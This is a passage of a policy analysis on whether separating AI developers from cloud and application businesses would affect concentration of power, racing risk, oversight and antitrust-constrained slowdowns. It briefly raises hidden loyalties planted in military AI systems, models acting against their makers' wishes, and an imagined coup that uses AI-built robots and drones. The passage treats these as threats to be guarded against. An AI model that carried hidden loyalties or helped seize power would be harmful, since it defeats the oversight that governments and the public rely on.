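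A cloud company also has little financial reason to question customers about their plans, because its income rises with use and a customer it turns away can go to a competitor. The neutrality rules that usually accompany separation would weaken this screening further, since a company that has to serve everyone on equal terms may not be able to refuse a customer whose plans worry it.

Independent developers with comparable models are a more promising check, and Forethought recommends several measures that depend on them. For example, it recommends that governments develop military systems with AI from more than one developer, so that no single company can plant a hidden loyalty in all of them. It thinks a single leading developer would be much more dangerous than several, though it sees a serious risk even with several. It also expects the number of leading developers to fall, because training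 costs are rising and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead.

Separation could make that worse. If losing cloud companies' investment drove one of the four developers in the example out of business and the others shared its customers equally, the index for models would rise from 2,500 to about 3,333. There would also be one fewer company able to check the others.

Some proposals would concentrate capability on purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies that would get the most advanced chips first and might eventually become their only buyer. The paper concedes that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Forethought advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants safeguards against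 coups built into any such plan. The joint-project proposal recognises that the number of frontier developers depends on who receives the chips. A separation law would change who owns the cloud companies but still let them promise all their chips to one developer.

A break-up would also have to come early. In one of Forethought's imaginary scenarios, a company has replaced its employees with AI and built factories full of robots by the time the government tries to break it up. The chief executive then has the robots build small drones that disable the government. This would take far more capable machines than exist in 2026, but a break-up could come too late even without the drones, since AT&T's took two years even though the company had agreed to it.

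### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies increasingly use their best models to develop the next ones, and separation has the least effect on this use. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that the productivity gain had brought some plans forward by six months.

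The advantage is not yet a runaway one. OpenAI's staff still decide what to research and whether to deploy a system, and a person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in 2026, remained well below its human researchers and engineers. But it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. In its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, by Mowshowitz's reading, and warns that the company will lose to competitors without it.

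A ban on owning a cloud would not affect any of this work, which runs on rented machines. A ban on owning applications would remove a developer's reason to reserve a strong model for its own products, but would also reduce what the developer earned by releasing one. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose for models might have more effect, but a developer would presumably argue that its own research staff are not customers.

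In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model internally to help build a stronger one. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days first, a rule proposed in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen otherwise. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and products, which slows a company trying to reach superhuman AI before its competitors.

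Faster progress would also make the same delay matter more. Suppose a company keeps each model to itself for three months. If the amount of research its AI can do doubles every year, its AI can do about 19% more than the public's. If that amount doubles every three months, its AI can do twice as much as the public's.

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their best internal models are too dangerous to release, according to Mills, and some people in the industry want to keep future ones for internal use. Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. This reply is persuasive for models that might act against their makers' wishes but weaker for misuse, because a company can vet its staff but not the public.

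Patel would also let the public versions refuse to do advanced AI research, to keep that ability from foreign competitors. The rule would therefore spread most of a model's abilities but leave the company with the one Patel fears most. Even so, the rule would affect internal use, which none of the separation proposals would do.

Separating companies also does not change how power is distributed within each one. Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the strongest models as those models become more dangerous, while AI takes over work that now requires many researchers. Today a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would need help from staff who might refuse or tell the press. A company that replaced most of its thousand researchers with AI would have few such people left, even if its owners stayed the same.

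### Copied and published weights

Separating ownership would disperse dangerous capability only if a model's owner were the only one able to run it, but Amazon's machines already hold a copy of Claude's weights. If Amazon or someone inside it broke the company's contract with Anthropic, or a thief got into the machines, separate ownership would not stop them from running the copy.

Publishing a model's weights disperses capability more than any change of ownership could. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that some of this dispersal may happen anyway. In its model, each increase in compute improves performance by less than the last, so the leaders' relative advantage over developers with little compute shrinks over time. Frontier capability could then become available almost everywhere, and governments would fail to contain it by restricting compute alone.

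Whether a shrinking gap matters depends on the task. Suppose that a hundred times more compute cuts a model's mistakes to a quarter. If a small developer's model gets 40% of steps wrong, the model of a leader with a hundred times the compute gets 10% wrong. After both multiply their compute by a hundred, the error rates are 10% and 2.5%, and the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 7.5. The small developer's model is now nearly as useful as the leader's for a single question. But on a task of twenty steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the small developer's model succeeds about 12% of the time and the leader's about 60%. Long tasks such as breaking into a well-defended network may stay out of the small developer's reach for much longer than the gap in single answers suggests.

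Compute also remains scarce even if weights spread widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Publishing weights removes the need to steal them, but someone with 80 chips can still run only ten copies of the model.

The companies with the most chips gain the most from published weights, and they include the cloud companies that separation would keep out of model development. Ramzanali's bill would still allow an independent Amazon Web Services to use AI internally, so it could download the strongest published model and run more copies of it than almost anyone else, without owning or contracting with a model developer.

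## What separation would do to safety and public oversight

Separation could change how carefully AI companies behave even if the same few companies still controlled the strongest models. It would change where developers get their money, who can check their work, and how many companies would have to agree for the industry to slow down.

### More developers and less caution

Economists who model a race to build advanced AI tend to find that extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research time to reduce the danger, and a catastrophe at one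 developer ruins them all. But a developer that gets through the takeoff early is more likely to win the market.

A developer in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the month cuts the total hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total future value. More developers raise the threshold because each bears a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to beat. With three developers and Gan's values, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, delay would be worthwhile at 0.25%.

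| Developers | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under one common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario and fitted the model to them, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more informative, but it also depends on assumptions. If every new developer brings its own danger, total risk rises with the number of developers in each case Gan calculated, even though a larger group may use less of its compute for capability research.

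Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

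A ban on owning both clouds and AI models would not by itself add a developer. If Barnett is right that it would keep newcomers out, safety would improve under both of these risk models because there would be fewer developers. If it attracted the new developers its supporters want, safety would decline under both. Neither risk model includes the danger Forethought describes, that a small group could use AI to seize power. Having several comparable developers provides some protection against that danger. A separation law could therefore reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another.

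Both models also assume a large reward for arriving first. An article in Lawfare disputes this because AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and AI products have few of the network effects that protect a leader. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that a lead shrinks by 40% to 50% a year supports the objection. But companies act on the reward they expect, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives three reasons to expect a large one: early users supply data that improves the model, a stronger internal model speeds up work on the next, and customers find it costly to switch.

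A small example shows how such an advantage can rush a release. Suppose two developers have similar models, with an 80% chance that both are safe and a 20% chance that both are unsafe. Testing will show which by next year, when the market will be worth 10 if the models are safe. Releasing now costs a developer 1 in expected accidents. If both wait, they split the market evenly and each expects 4. If only one releases now and takes 70% of next year's market, it expects 4.6 and the other 2.4. Each therefore does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, and both end up with 3. If an early release won only 55% of the market, both would wait.

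Separating models from applications might help here, because a developer that lost its chatbot would lose much of its user data, though it would keep the advantage of using its own strongest model for research. Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem. When testing is unreliable, too few developers may release the technology, because each waits for another to find out whether it is safe.

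Competition probably makes AI safer when it comes to everyday faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from quality, so fierce competition should encourage companies to spend on preventing many kinds of accident. But the paper also finds that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

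*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies these everyday faults in a market that is already separated, with one model supplier and several competing application companies. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies spend more on preventing this than would maximise their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the gain from a safer model. A company that owned both the model and an application would keep the whole gain on its own application, so a split could weaken its reason to make the model safer. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard raises safety spending, though a strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

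### Life without a parent's income

Separation would cut some model developers off from cloud or advertising profits. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether losing that money makes developers less careful depends on how many competitors they have. More money per firm always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, they also spend enough of it on safety to lower the risk, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which summarises the work. When there are many, extra money makes the race more dangerous. The number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, so it is impossible to say whether three leading developers are above or below it.

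Gan's formula suggests another effect, although Gan does not discuss separation. A developer inside Google has a search engine and a cloud business to lose in a catastrophe, so leadership in AI is only part of its future. After a split, leadership in AI would be nearly all it had, which raises π in the formula. With π at 25% instead of 50%, three developers spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. With π at 75%, they spend as much as they can and the chance rises to 81%. Google's reluctance to release its early chatbot LaMDA is consistent with developers being more cautious when they have other businesses to lose.

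A rich parent company or investor can also push a developer to hurry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Google's in Anthropic might weaken the priority both developers said they gave to safety. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic are one such pressure. Selling the stakes would remove that pressure, but other shareholders also want revenue.

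There is little empirical evidence. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player ahead faster, but increased the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If separation left developers with less money than Google or Meta, more of them would be behind, although a company's managers may not behave like volunteers in a game. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions early airlines that cut corners on safety when their profit margins were thin. It also notes that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market are lacking, and that concern for their reputation encourages companies to invest in safety.

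### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Ramzanali recommends "know-your-customer" duties for cloud companies alongside separation, similar to the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Under these duties, a cloud company would confirm a customer's legal identity and owners before renting out machines, check those names against sanctions lists, and ask what large orders were for. It would keep records and might have to tell the government about very large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that covered foreign customers.

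Lennart Heim and colleagues argued the same year that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. The cloud companies could protect model weights stored on their machines, keep records for officials, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off service.

A cloud company with no models of its own would be more credible in this role, and developers might be more willing to explain their training plans to it than to a competitor. If Amazon refused to serve a developer whose model competed with Nova, the developer could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

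But a reporting rule is easier to evade in a market with many cloud companies. Suppose the law requires a report on any training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the size at which Sanders's bill counts a model as large. A customer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. If the customer divided the work equally among four cloud companies, each would handle only a quarter of the total and none would have to report it. Slow connections between data centres make it hard to divide a single run this way, but a customer could more easily do successive stages of training in different places. Ramzanali's proposals to make moving between clouds easier would help customers who are evading the rule as well as honest ones. The companies could solve this by comparing their records, or a government office could collect and compare them.

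The law would have to give a provider that earns its income from rent a reason to refuse customers. Suppose a questionable customer brings in $15 million of profit a year and the fine for serving it illegally is $500 million. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the expected fine is $10 million and the provider keeps the customer, but at 5% the expected fine rises to $25 million and the provider turns the customer away.

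The same fine would not make a provider turn away a frontier developer. Anthropic has promised Google an average of about $16.5 billion a year, which would yield about $5 billion of profit at a 30% margin. Google would still profit from the deal even if it were certain to be fined $500 million. Know-your-customer rules can therefore screen small and disguised customers, but the government would have to supervise the largest developers itself. Any neutrality rule would also have to let providers refuse customers on security grounds.

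Checks on who uses a model matter, as do checks on who rents machines. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Chinese laboratories have disguised their identity to use American models and trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. A White House official has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with Anthropic's Fable model. Signs of a distillation campaign, such as similar accounts, network addresses and prompts, are spread across many companies. A separation law that led to more independent hosts would spread them further.

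### The order that withdrew two models

The American government has already acted directly on AI developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because officials were worried about what the models could do. Just Security reports that the controls lasted 18 days. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners".

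These cases support the view that a few developers are easier to supervise. The government had to deal only with Anthropic to remove two of the strongest models in the world, because Anthropic controlled access to both. Anthropic did not need to own its data centres for this to work, so vertical integration made no difference. If a separation law led developers to license their weights to a dozen independent hosts, an order to remove a model would have to reach all of them, and officials would have to trust each one to delete or disable its copy. An order cannot recall weights that a developer has published.

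The ability to switch off a model in a day is also dangerous, because a government can use the threat to obtain other things, such as a version without safeguards for its own use. A company that sells only models is especially exposed, since an order like June's could stop most of its income, while Google could rely on advertising. But officials can put pressure on a broad company in more ways. Google was a defendant in two federal monopoly cases when the order came, and it also needs permits and government customers.

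Each new developer that can build a dangerous model makes supervision harder, because a government has to control all of them to keep such a model off the market. More developers also make it easier for a government to find one willing to supply a model for an improper purpose. But a government that controlled one of three developers would still face two others with comparable models. That benefit would be lost if all three needed the same official's permission to release anything.

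Clear rules would reduce the danger of arbitrary orders more than a change in ownership could. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the industry had bet on a hands-off government, and the administration's plan to vet models left some in it wishing for Biden-style regulation. According to Just Security, the executive order behind the vetting asked for a "voluntary" 30-day review before release.

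### Who would have to agree to slow down

A frontier developer that wants to slow down needs the others to do the same. In Gan's model, when one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up, without any agreement or government order. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because one firm can build a large lead before the other notices.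 Separation would not make developers' internal models any more visible.

An explicit agreement becomes harder as the group grows. Three developers have three pairs that must trust each other, while six have fifteen. The group could also include cloud companies if the agreement relied on them to verify each developer's compute use. On 29 September 2026 six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

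Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Just Security warns that an agreement to limit the release of new models could resemble a cut in output. Safety is a poor defence even when courts weigh the effects. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

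Separation would bring more decisions under the antitrust law on agreements between companies. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company cannot illegally conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, so this law doesn't apply when Google limits the compute it gives Gemini. If the cloud and the model belonged to different companies, the same decision would be an agreement between them. Courts are more lenient with agreements between a supplier and its customer than with those between competitors, but several cloud companies that agreed to refuse the same developer would face a serious legal risk.

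Fear of antitrust law already affects how AI companies behave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Its director testified that members had not discussed how to counter it. The Just Security account comes from people who helped shape a bill to change this and so have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but the testimony is specific.

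### The request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed the same day, though Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the safety work.

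Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of subscriptions, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent subscribers across the country. They will have difficulty proving that public statements of support amounted to an agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

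The industry asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

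The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown could protect both the public and the leaders' position. In Gan's model, the common rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% is defined as the one that maximises the developers' joint profits.

Congress had begun work on a narrower exemption before September. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had at one point secured one in the annual defence bill. On 23 July, Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced H.R. 9914, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which went to the House Judiciary Committee. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

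Its companion, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce those risks if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce these risks, with "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

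The exclusive-purpose test will be hard to meet if a slowdown is also profitable. A market leader would gain from delaying its competitors even if it sincerely feared an accident. The bill explicitly bans price-fixing and dividing up markets when companies share information, but not when they agree to delay, so the test is the main protection against abuse. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret and would not have to approve an agreement before it took effect. The public might therefore not know that the leading developers had agreed to hold back a model, or why.

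The bill would cover cloud companies as well as developers, so an independent Amazon Web Services could join an agreement to limit training and help enforce it. It would also protect cloud companies that compared records to detect a customer splitting its work among them. Separation would then damage coordination less than it would under present law, though each new company would still have to consent.

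A law that limited every developer's training or release schedule would not need their consent or an antitrust exemption. The number of companies would then matter mainly for the cost of inspecting them. But American law would not bind developers in China. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that the American lead had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, so a long delay in the United States could leave Chinese developers with the strongest models.
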